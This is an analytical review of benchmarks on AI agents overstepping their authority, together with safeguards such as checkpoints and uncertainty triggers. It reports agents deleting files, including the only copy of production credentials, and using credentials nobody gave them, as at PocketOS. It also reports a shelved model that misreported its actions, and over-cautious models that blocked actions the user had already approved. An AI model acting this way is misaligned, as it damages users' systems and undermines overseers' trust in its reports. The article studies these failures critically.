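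The type of system mattered more than the warning. Agents exceeded the necessary scope in 14.4–37.6% of runs when the task involved a contained object, such as a ticket or a build file. The rate was 59.8% for deployment and traffic control and 77.2% for infrastructure settings, where changing a shared routing rule or quota can affect services the user never mentioned.

Desktop agents also guess when a task leaves out a detail they need, as 30 of the 90 Blind-Act tasks do. In one, the user tells the agent to run the script that organizes a folder, but the folder contains two scripts. Agents often chose a script by its name without reading it, and all the files disappeared. Across nine models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, agents showed an intention to act on such a guess in 74.0% of these tasks and carried it out in 42.6%.

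The gap between those figures is partly due to the agents' lack of skill. Llama-3.2-11B, a small model, showed the intention in 76.6% of the ambiguous tasks but completed the action in only 16.6%. Shayegani and colleagues conclude that small models only look safer because they often fail at what they attempt. Recognizing a risk did not always stop an agent. In another task, o4-mini wrote that a requested permission setting was insecure and named a safer one, but still typed the insecure command.

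### Stating the limits in the prompt

Some prompts in the overeager-agents benchmark state the agent's limits, while others leave the agent to infer them. In one scenario, the user asked for a tidy-up of a folder containing two junk files, two project files and an old settings file with the only copy of a company's production credentials. Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, deleted all five files. In another scenario, the user asked an agent to deploy a service to staging. The agent searched the command history for a database password, wrote it into a configuration file and completed the deployment. Like the agent at PocketOS, it used a credential that nobody had given it for the task.

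Qu and colleagues ran 76 scenarios twice in Claude Code to measure the effect of a stated scope. The two versions differed only in whether the prompt set out what the user consented to.

| Model in Claude Code | Overstepped with scope stated | Overstepped without it |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6 | 0.0% | 17.1% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 3.9% | 21.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.9% | 15.8% |

A safety test whose prompt lists what is off limits measures whether the agent obeys a written rule. It provides little evidence of whether the agent would have inferred the same limit from context.

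However, the effect nearly disappeared in the main benchmark of 500 scenarios, which also varied the prompt's style, the files and the traps. With GLM-4.6, Claude Code overstepped in 14.4% of scenarios that gave no hint about scope and in 11.8% of those that explicitly ruled actions out. The difference of 2.6 percentage points is not statistically significant. Qu and colleagues attribute the smaller effect to the extra variation and treat the larger effect in the small set as an upper bound for a sensitive group of scenarios. Extra variation should not by itself shrink an average effect in a balanced design, so stating the scope probably helps a lot in some situations and very little in many others. Results on the small set were also unstable, with MiniMax's figure falling from 21.1% to 6.6% when the random choices in the scenarios changed.

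The agent program seemed to matter more than the model. The table shows how often each combination overstepped on the main benchmark.

| Agent program | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | MiniMax-M2.7 | GLM-4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 27.7% | 11.8% | 12.8% |
| Gemini CLI | 10.4% | 10.0% | 13.1% |
| Codex CLI | 5.4% | 6.6% | 13.5% |
| OpenHands | 1.1% | 0.2% | 4.5% |

Qu and colleagues call OpenHands an "ask-to-continue" framework and the other three permissive, and they attribute the low rates to the asking. But they had switched off confirmation prompts in OpenHands, as they had in Claude Code and Codex CLI, so a confirmation step cannot explain the difference. OpenHands also completed 74.8% of the tasks, more than any of the others, so it did not stay within bounds by doing less. The programs' different built-in instructions and tools could have contributed, as could the time limit, which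 was twice as long for OpenHands.

The highest figure, 27.7%, is doubtful. The paper's appendix implies that 8.8% of those runs contained a critical violation, which would be 44 of 500 runs, but it reports only 14 critical violations in total, so the figure is probably based on well under 500 runs. The contrast between OpenHands and the other programs also appears with the other two models, so it does not depend on this figure.

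### Pressure, harm and reasoning effort

AuthorizationBench tests newer models: GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3. Zhang and colleagues developed its 286 tasks from 44 documented cases in which an agent exceeded its instructions. Each task puts some pressure on the agent to overstep. For instance, an expired instruction may still seem to apply, or the permitted route may take more steps than a forbidden shortcut. Every model attempted every task in three agent programs and at two levels of reasoning effort, for a total of 6,864 runs.

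Agents exceeded their authority in 19.2% of all runs and in 19.1% of runs where they completed the task. Rates for individual combinations ranged from 10.5%, with GPT-5.6 Sol, to 26.6%, with GLM 5.3. Combinations that completed more tasks did not exceed their authority more or less often.

In 118 of the 286 tasks behind the 19.2% figure, the pressure comes from an attacker, who might plant a false approval in a document. These tasks may have lowered the average, since in 87 matched pairs of tasks, agents overstepped in 17.6% of runs under malicious pressure and 23.5% under ordinary pressure. One plausible reason for the difference is that developers have trained models to resist planted commands but have paid less attention to ordinary pressure.

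Another 91 pairs differed in whether the forbidden action would cause direct harm, such as a loss of money or private data. Agents overstepped in 17.9% of runs when the action would cause such harm and 20.8% when it would not, a difference that could be due to chance. UnderspecBench used a different method and also found that possible damage did not make agents more cautious, which makes it more credible that this is a general weakness of these agents.

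More reasoning did not help on average either, with rates of 19.3% at low effort and 19.1% at high effort. But GPT-5.6 Sol's rate fell from 17.0% to 13.9%, while Claude Sonnet 5's rose from 16.2% to 19.6%, and both changes were statistically significant. A developer therefore can't assume that longer reasoning will make an agent more or less likely to respect its limits.

Zhang and colleagues also ran 30 of the tasks three times with every combination of model, effort and program. In 24.3% of these cases, the agent overstepped in at least one of the three attempts. If each attempt had independently had a 19.2% chance of overstepping, the figure would have been about 47%. Agents evidently tend to overstep repeatedly in the same situations, so an average over many tasks can hide a few where an agent is very unreliable.

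### Agents that consulted the user

In AuthorizationBench, agents can ask a simulated user questions. They overstepped their authority in 14.0% of the 2,182 runs in which they asked a question before finishing the task, and in 21.6% of the other 4,682 runs. The association remained after Zhang and colleagues adjusted for the model, agent program, reasoning effort and area of work.

This does not prove that asking prevented the violations. The agents chose when to ask, and the adjustment did not compare runs on the same task. An obvious gap in a task's instructions might both prompt a question and make the boundary easy to see, so questions and good behaviour would occur together even if the answers changed nothing. An agent that happens to be more cautious in a run may also ask more and overstep less.

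The timing of the questions complicates the comparison further. Agents asked at least one question in 313 of the runs in which they overstepped, but in 214 of these they first asked only after the first violation. Counting those 214 as runs without a question would make asking look far more effective, with violation rates of 4.9% for runs with a question and 25.2% for runs without. That comparison would also be unfair, because a run without a violation would count as one with a question whenever the agent asked, while a run with a violation would count only if the agent asked before the first violation.

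The simulated user also made consultation unusually effective, because it knew the list of forbidden actions and had instructions to refuse any that the agent proposed. Real users may be busy, may not know which actions are dangerous, or may approve a request because the agent has made it sound sensible. Zhang and colleagues call for studies with real people before anyone interprets the association as a benefit of asking. Randomly allowing or forbidding questions across runs of the same tasks would at least separate the effect of asking from the agent's own caution.

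### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

None of the four benchmarks tested OpenAI's GPT-6 models. OpenAI reports in its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra that the model stays within its authorized scope better than GPT-5.6 Sol. The next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, was worse at this, and OpenAI announced on 28 September 2026 that it had shelved the release.

*OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model tended to go beyond its authorized tasks without checking back, and that in some tests it did not accurately disclose what it had done. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* adds that the model used external tools and services without asking for permission. False reports make overreach worse because a user who gets one has no reason to look for damage while it can still be undone.

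Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model had improved on "model laziness", OpenAI's term for stopping before a task is complete. OpenAI's Saachi Jain described a trade-off between keeping an agent within its permitted scope and letting it push through obstacles. A model trained to persist can treat a missing permission as another obstacle.

Digital Trends' *OpenAI cancels its next AI model* reports that OpenAI treats the decision as separate from its pause in training that month. The company plans to find the cause and train later versions from the same base model, rewarding the correct behaviour. These accounts all rely on one interview with The Wall Street Journal and none gives a rate, so it is impossible to say how much worse GPT-6.1 Astra was than its predecessor or how it would have scored on any of the benchmarks.

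### From benchmark rates to incidents

Every benchmark rate is an average over the tasks the researchers chose, so a rate of 19.2% does not mean that one in five tasks at a company will end in a violation, let alone in damage. Zhang and colleagues started from known failures, and Shayegani and colleagues refined their tasks until they reliably produced the behaviour under study. Many requests in everyday work give an agent no reason to exceed its authority.

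How often agents overstep depends heavily on the mix of prompts, even when the tasks stay the same. Pooled figures from UnderspecBench imply that agents overstepped in about 23% of all runs when the prompt clearly identified the target and about 54% when the prompt was vaguest. At those rates, agents would overstep in about 26% of runs at a company whose staff wrote nine clear prompts for every very vague one, and about 51% at a company with the reverse ratio. The published average represents neither company, because UnderspecBench uses each of its four levels of clarity equally often.

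The test conditions also removed protections that a company might have. UnderspecBench ran without confirmation prompts, and AuthorizationBench deliberately left the forbidden action technically possible, which a real company could prevent by withholding the necessary permission. But AuthorizationBench was milder than real use in another way, because its runs lasted at most about five minutes or 35 turns, too short to reveal problems that develop over days, such as an agent losing track of an old instruction.

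An estimate of real incidents would need at least five quantities:

expected incidents = number of tasks × share of tasks with an opportunity to overstep × probability that the agent oversteps × probability that nothing blocks the action × probability that it causes damage.

Suppose a company gives its agents 100,000 tasks a month, and one in 1,000 resembles an AuthorizationBench task. Suppose also that permissions stop half of the oversteps and that one in ten of the rest causes damage. These four figures are invented. With an overstep rate of 19.2%, the company should expect about one damaging incident a month, or almost ten if one task in 100 resembled the benchmark. A benchmark can estimate only the overstep rate, and only for tasks like its own. The other four figures depend on the company's work and safeguards, so the company has to measure them itself.

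## Whether uncertainty and precondition checks reduce overreach

The direct way to find out whether a safeguard makes agents overstep less often is to run the same tasks with and without it, then count the harmful actions it prevents, the legitimate actions it blocks, and the extra questions people have to answer. Most published experiments count only one or two of these, and several record only whether the agent finished its task.

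### How completion scores reward guessing

Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Designing for Doubt*, use *compliance bias* to mean the incentive for an agent to proceed when it lacks the information or authority to do so safely. They trace it to three sources. People who rate a model's answers during training tend to prefer confident ones that complete the task. Benchmarks score completion, and companies track completion rates and the number of turns, so an agent that asks a necessary question looks worse.

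Some benchmarks don't reward agents for checking before they act or for stopping. AgentBench compares the final state of a database with the correct one, so an agent that guesses a record's identifier correctly scores as well as one that looked it up. Kapoor and others found that graders of web agents give a score of zero both to an agent that stops and to one that leaks a user's credit card.

Suppose an agent's guess is right with probability g, and a benchmark gives 1 point for a correct result and 0 for anything else. Guessing then scores g on average. Stopping to ask scores 0 if nobody is there to answer, so guessing is better however small g is. If a wrong action lost L points, guessing would score g − L(1 − g) on average, which is positive only when g is above L/(1 + L). With L = 9, the agent should guess only if it is more than 90% sure.

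The arithmetic is sound, but it does not show that scoring made today's agents behave as they do. Showing that would require training the same model under two scoring rules. A completion score can also reward doing nothing. In one of the paper's examples, an agent that returned only empty responses scored 38% on τ-bench, more than GPT-4o.

### The Informed Abstention Framework

Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian propose that an agent pause whenever a precondition of its next action is missing. The agent must then name what is missing and identify a specific way to obtain it. Their framework distinguishes three gaps.

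| Gap | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | The user requests a $500 bonus for Sarah, and two employees have that name | Ask which Sarah |
| Verification | The agent restarts a server but can't confirm that it is running again | Make one limited check, then continue or hand over to a person |
| Authority | The user requests a $5,000 bonus that needs explicit approval | State the exact payment and ask for approval |

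Whether a gap exists depends on the operation, not on the agent's confidence. A payment tool, for example, needs an employee number, an amount and a reason, and company policy determines which payments need approval. A program outside the model can therefore do most of the checking. In the test version, one checkpoint confirms that every required field is present. A second uses a separate GPT-4o model to determine from the conversation whether the user approved this action. A third checks the system after the action for the expected change, up to five times at half-second intervals.

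The researchers tested the checkpoints on simulated tools for personnel and server management. They used 120 hazardous scenarios, in which something was missing, and 24 safe ones, in which the user had already given explicit approval. Each of seven models ran under three conditions: a prompt with no safety instruction, a prompt that discouraged guessing and encouraged confirmation, and the checkpoints. Each table cell gives the share of hazardous scenarios in which the agent stopped or raised a warning, then the share of authorized actions it carried out.

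| Model | No safety instruction | Instruction in the prompt | Checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53.3% / 79.2% | 83.3% / 4.2% | 90.0% / 91.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 68.3% / 70.8% | 77.5% / 79.2% | 90.0% / 83.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50.8% / 91.7% | 63.3% / 83.3% | 87.5% / 75.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.2% / 25.0% | 75.8% / 4.2% | 90.8% / 75.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 61.7% / 29.2% | 75.8% / 8.3% | 90.0% / 79.2% |
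| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.0% / 45.8% | 81.7% / 62.5% | 90.8% / 91.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 74.2% / 54.2% | 77.5% / 66.7% | 88.3% / 83.3% |

With the checkpoints, the models blocked 87.5–91% of hazardous actions and carried out 75–92% of authorized ones. With the prompt alone, their behavior was much less predictable, and GPT-4o carried out only one of the 24 authorized actions because it kept asking for confirmation that the user had already given.

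The paper concludes that the checkpoints beat the prompt on both safety and usability, but Llama is an exception, carrying out 22 authorized actions with no safety instruction, 20 with the prompt and 18 with the checkpoints. The two Claude models also fit poorly with a general bias towards proceeding. They held back at least seven in ten authorized actions under a prompt that told them not to delay. The paper counts this as a second form of compliance bias, although it is the opposite of a bias towards proceeding.

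### Who wrote the scenarios and the rules

The scenarios began as 24 hand-written cases adapted from four published benchmarks. GPT-4o-mini wrote five variations of each, and the researchers reviewed all 144 and replaced ambiguous ones. They also wrote the rules that the checkpoints enforce, including the required fields and the list of actions that need approval. The hazards and the checks therefore follow the same three categories. The test shows that checks can work against dangers the rule writers foresaw, but it provides no evidence about dangers nobody foresaw, such as backups stored inside the volume they protect.

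The usability figures also come from few cases. If every original case produced six scenarios, the 24 safe scenarios come from only four cases. Even if all 24 were independent, 18 successes would be compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 53% to 90%.

A more serious problem is that the checkpoint condition used the same safety prompt plus an instruction to proceed without asking again if the user had already confirmed. This instruction covers exactly the situation in the safe scenarios, so GPT-4o's jump from 4.2% to 91.7% may come from the instruction and not from the checkpoints. A fourth condition, with the instruction but no checkpoints, would have separated the two effects.

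Some actions counted as blocked may still have taken effect, because the third checkpoint runs after the action and its warnings count as blocks. This could affect the 24 verification scenarios, a fifth of the hazardous set. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian attribute the 9–12.5% not counted as blocked to cases in which the agent declined without calling a tool, so the checkpoints never ran. But an agent that declines does no damage, and the paper doesn't report how many hazardous actions took effect.

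The paper reports that every time a checkpoint blocked an action, the error message named the missing precondition. This was guaranteed because the message always includes that name, and nobody tested whether users found it helpful.

The checkpoints also protect only the tools they are attached to. At PocketOS, the agent sent its command directly to Railway with a token it had found. An approval check on a dedicated "delete volume" tool would have blocked the deletion, which nobody had requested, but only if the agent had used that tool. A company would have to put the check on Railway's side, or on every route by which the agent can send commands. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian consider writing rules manageable for a small set of tools, but expect it to become a governance problem with hundreds.

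### Predicting failure and choosing when to intervene

Other researchers let the agent's uncertainty trigger the check, which avoids writing a rule for each tool. This assumes that the moments when an agent is likely to fail are also the moments when a check would help. Lin and colleagues separate the two questions. The probability of failure says how a run will probably end, while the value of intervening is

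probability of success with the intervention − probability of success without it.

A question to Crane a minute before the PocketOS deletion could have saved the database, even though the agent may have seemed likely to succeed at that point. Once the deletion had happened, failure was nearly certain, but asking would have prevented nothing.

*Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* by Zhang and colleagues tests the uncertainty-based approach. The agent keeps its earlier confidence scores and reasons for doubt in memory. When its stated confidence falls below the threshold described earlier, the model proposes three alternatives, and the program selects the one with the highest combined confidence and agreement. If the score is still too low, the agent rereads its full history and tries again.

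| Method | Household tasks completed (ALFWorld) | Shopping tasks completed (WebShop) |
|---|---|---|
| No reflection | 63.6% | 29.3% |
| Unguided reflection | 66.4% | 33.4% |
| Voting among several samples | 69.5% | 37.1% |
| Reflection triggered by low confidence, with memory | 74.3% | 42.9% |

The comparison with voting shows that extra samples alone do not explain the gain. The paper also reports that the method corrected 14.3% of the basic agent's failures and turned 3.6% of its successes into failures. These figures match the gain of 10.7 percentage points on ALFWorld only if both are shares of all tasks. In that case, the method corrected about 39% of the failures and lost about 6% of the successes. All these results measure task success. Because a wrong purchase and an abandoned search both count as failures, the results do not show whether the agent did less damage.

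In *From Uncertainty to Action*, Li, Duan and colleagues (2026) directly measured the value of intervening. They used 1,864 recorded runs by two open-weight models, Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.6-35B, on ALFWorld, WebShop and AppWorld (where an agent writes code to operate simulated apps). For every step except the last, and for each of four kinds of advice, they replayed the run up to that step, inserted the advice as a message and let the agent finish. The four kinds were the agent's own reflection, a critic's review, a stronger model's choice of action, and guidance compiled from past failures. This produced about 82,000 alternative endings.

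They then compared these endings with 14 uncertainty scores computed from the models' token probabilities. On AppWorld, a classifier that used all 14 scores detected failing runs with an AUROC of up to 0.73 for Gemma and 0.71 for Qwen. But the scores that best detected failing runs were not the best at locating the steps where advice helped. The correlation between the two rankings was −0.12 for Gemma and −0.41 for Qwen. One score, the probability the model assigns to its own output being true, was worse than chance at detecting Qwen's failures, with an AUROC of 0.44. It was still the most consistent guide to where advice helped, though a weak one, since its typical correlation with the measured benefit was only 0.15 for advice based on past failures.

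In runs that advice could rescue, advice helped the agent most in the middle, but the step that a judge marked as the first error usually came in the last third. Advice helped less at steps judged wrong than at steps judged correct. The agent may already have lost the chance to take a better approach by the time a mistake is visible.

Advice could also spoil a run that would have succeeded. Advice given at a random step lowered the average score of successful AppWorld runs by up to 0.14 for Gemma and 0.32 for Qwen, on a scale from 0 to 1. Li and colleagues therefore trained a monitor on the measured endings and limited the share of successful runs it may disturb. The monitor raised the average score in all 12 combinations of benchmark, model and timing, by 7.8 percentage points on average. Almost half of the total gain came from the two combinations with Qwen on ALFWorld, and without them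 the average is 4.9 points.

The same experiment included the low-confidence trigger from *Agentic Uncertainty Quantification*, without that method's memory or sampling of alternatives. The trigger raised the score in seven of the 12 combinations and lowered it in five. Gemma stated a confidence of 1.0 at 86% of its steps, so the trigger could rarely fire. These results suggest that the trigger was not the main reason for the gain in the original paper, but they don't refute that gain, which came from the complete method and mostly larger models.

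Li and colleagues use "harm" to mean a lower task score, not damage to anyone. Half of their combinations also let the monitor wait until a run had finished and then roll it back to an earlier step. That is possible in a simulator, but not after an agent has sent a payment.

### Higher scores with more critical errors

Liu, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Last Doubt*, counted one kind of harmful action, the *critical error*, which is an irreversible action taken without the required authorization. They used ToolSandbox, which simulates conversations that involve tools. At each of 1,036 decision points, they copied the environment and tried every permitted type of action: asking the user, searching, making a reversible change, or making an irreversible one. The agent then finished the task by itself. For each of the 3,115 outcomes, they recorded whether the agent succeeded, how much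 interaction it needed, and whether it made a critical error.

SURE-Act, a small model trained on these outcomes, chooses the type of action for the main agent. It hands back control after proposing the same type three times in a row. On 89 task families not seen in training, it raised the overall score, which runs from 0 to 1, by 0.0575 with a 4-billion-parameter agent, 0.0216 with an 8-billion one and 0.0252 with a 14-billion one. The first two gains could be due to the particular tasks, since their confidence intervals include zero when they allow for differences between families.

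Critical errors rose in every evaluation for which Liu and colleagues report them. They rose by 2.2 percentage points on the original tasks with the 8-billion-parameter agent, and by 0.4 and 1.2 points on the unseen tasks with the 8- and 4-billion-parameter agents. With the rules that lowered the overall score, the agent made fewer critical errors than the unmodified agent did. A developer who looked only at the score would therefore have chosen the controller that took more unauthorized actions. Liu and colleagues say their result concerns competence, not safety.

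Part of the cause may be how the controller values actions. It treats a critical error as exactly cancelling one completed task, which is a small penalty for something irreversible. It also asked the user at only 0.36% of decision points and did not detect when a question was necessary. In 24 matched pairs of cases, the researchers moved a missing fact from the environment, where a search would find it, to the user's private knowledge. This changed the right choice from searching to asking, but the controller did not make that switch correctly in any pair.

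Intervening more often did not improve scores. Without the rule for handing back control, the controller overrode the agent at 93% of decision points and lowered the overall score by 0.07 on the original tasks. Adapted versions of two published methods, including the question-asking agent by Suri and others, intervened at every decision point and scored about 0.15 below SURE-Act. These versions used only each method's decision rule, so their scores don't show how the complete systems would perform.

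### Listing assumptions before acting

There appears to be no published controlled experiment that requires agents to list or verify their assumptions before acting and then measures the damage they cause. The two closest tests each lack part of this design. In the Informed Abstention Framework, a program checks preconditions that people wrote in advance, so the agent never has to notice an assumption. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, the reflection prompt tells the agent to mark each task requirement as confirmed by an output, only assumed, or not yet obtained. But the prompt also makes the agent name its next goal, and the outcome measured is again the task score rather than damage.

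In AuthorizationBench, asking questions was associated with less overstepping, but this does not show that asking reduced it, because the agents chose when to ask. A suitable experiment would give the same tasks to agents randomly assigned either to list and check their assumptions or to write an equally long plan. The second group is needed because any benefit might come from the extra thinking alone. The tasks would also need to involve false assumptions that the agents could discover, since otherwise there would be nothing to correct.

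### Evidence from breast screening

Medicine has larger and more realistic tests of a related idea, using a model's score to decide how much human attention a case gets. In much of Europe, two radiologists read every screening mammogram. The Swedish trial MASAI randomly assigned about 106,000 women to this standard or to AI-supported reading. In the AI group, software gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The radiologists also saw the score, and the software marked suspicious areas in higher-risk images.

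The German study PRAIM was observational and covered 463,094 women at 12 sites. Two radiologists still read every examination, with the software's score guiding their attention. The software labelled more than half of the examinations as normal. If a radiologist passed an image that the software rated as highly suspicious, a "safety net" prompted them to look again.

| Result per 1,000 women | MASAI, AI | MASAI, standard | PRAIM, AI | PRAIM, standard |
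|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 6.4 | 5.0 | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Women called back for more tests | 21 | 19 | 37.4 | 38.3 |
| Cancers found between screenings | 1.55 | 1.76 | – | – |

MASAI's AI group needed 44% fewer readings. The last row shows the trial's primary outcome, the rate of *interval cancers*, which Gommers and colleagues published in *The Lancet* in January 2026. Interval cancers appear after a clear screening result, so they include cancers that the readers missed. The rate in the AI group was 0.88 times the standard rate, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The trial therefore rules out an increase of 20%, the limit the researchers set in advance, but it does not prove a reduction.

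This trial is stronger evidence than any of the agent experiments because it randomly assigned real patients and measured missed disease. It supports the principle behind CASEL's simulation, that checks do more good when they go to the riskiest cases. But in the AI group, the AI both allocated readers and marked the images, and the trial can't separate the effects of the two. Some of the additional cancers found at screening might never have caused symptoms.

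PRAIM is weaker evidence about cause and effect because radiologists decided for each examination whether to use the AI display, and they could see the software's label before they chose. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, who reported the study in *Nature Medicine* in 2025, adjusted for this statistically, but that can miss differences nobody recorded. Some of these researchers work for Vara, which makes the software.

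The risk scores in both studies estimated how likely cancer was, not how reliable that estimate was, so they did not measure epistemic uncertainty. An ordinary image and one from an unfamiliar scanner could both score 2, although the second score would be much less reliable. MASAI's rule would send both images to a single reader. Neither study tested a system that assigns readers by epistemic uncertainty, which would send the unfamiliar image to two readers despite its low score.

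### Costs of checking

The rarer hazards are, the more legitimate actions a check interrupts for each hazard it stops. The Informed Abstention test had five hazardous scenarios for every safe one, but safe requests are far more common in most companies. Suppose 10 of 1,000 sensitive actions are hazardous (an invented figure). At the rates measured for Claude Opus 4.6, the checkpoints would stop nine of the ten hazardous actions and interrupt about 206 of the 990 legitimate ones, or 23 for every hazard stopped. At GPT-4o's rates, they would interrupt about nine for every hazard stopped. That may be acceptable for protecting a production database, but not for booking meeting rooms. Needless interruptions also add to approval fatigue.

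Questions can be the main drawback even when a method works as designed, as with KnowNo's kitchen robot. In *Agents' Last Doubt*, the two adapted methods lengthened each conversation by about half a turn on average, mostly with questions, and raised the measured cost of interaction. SURE-Act added 0.13 turns and lowered that cost, but the extra critical errors make the reduction look less attractive.

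The delay these checks add varies widely. The third checkpoint in the Informed Abstention Framework adds at most about 2.5 seconds, which hardly matters for a bonus payment. Reflection takes longer because the model has to generate several alternatives, and Zhang and colleagues warn that the pauses may be unacceptable in real-time use. Raising their threshold from 0.9 to 0.95 made the agent check even trivial steps, with little gain in accuracy. When a check has to finish within a fraction of a second, as in automatic ground-collision avoidance, engineers have to compute the safe response in advance.

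False reassurance is harder to measure because nobody records how much caution is lost when a check passes. In *Agentic Uncertainty Quantification*, reflection often raised the agent's confidence more in runs that failed than in runs that succeeded. A user who relied on the higher figure would have trusted the wrong runs. In PRAIM, radiologists found 20 cancers in examinations that the software had labelled normal. The software's safety net led to 204 diagnoses, so it helped far more often than it misled, but a clinic that stopped reading "normal" images would have missed those 20 cancers.
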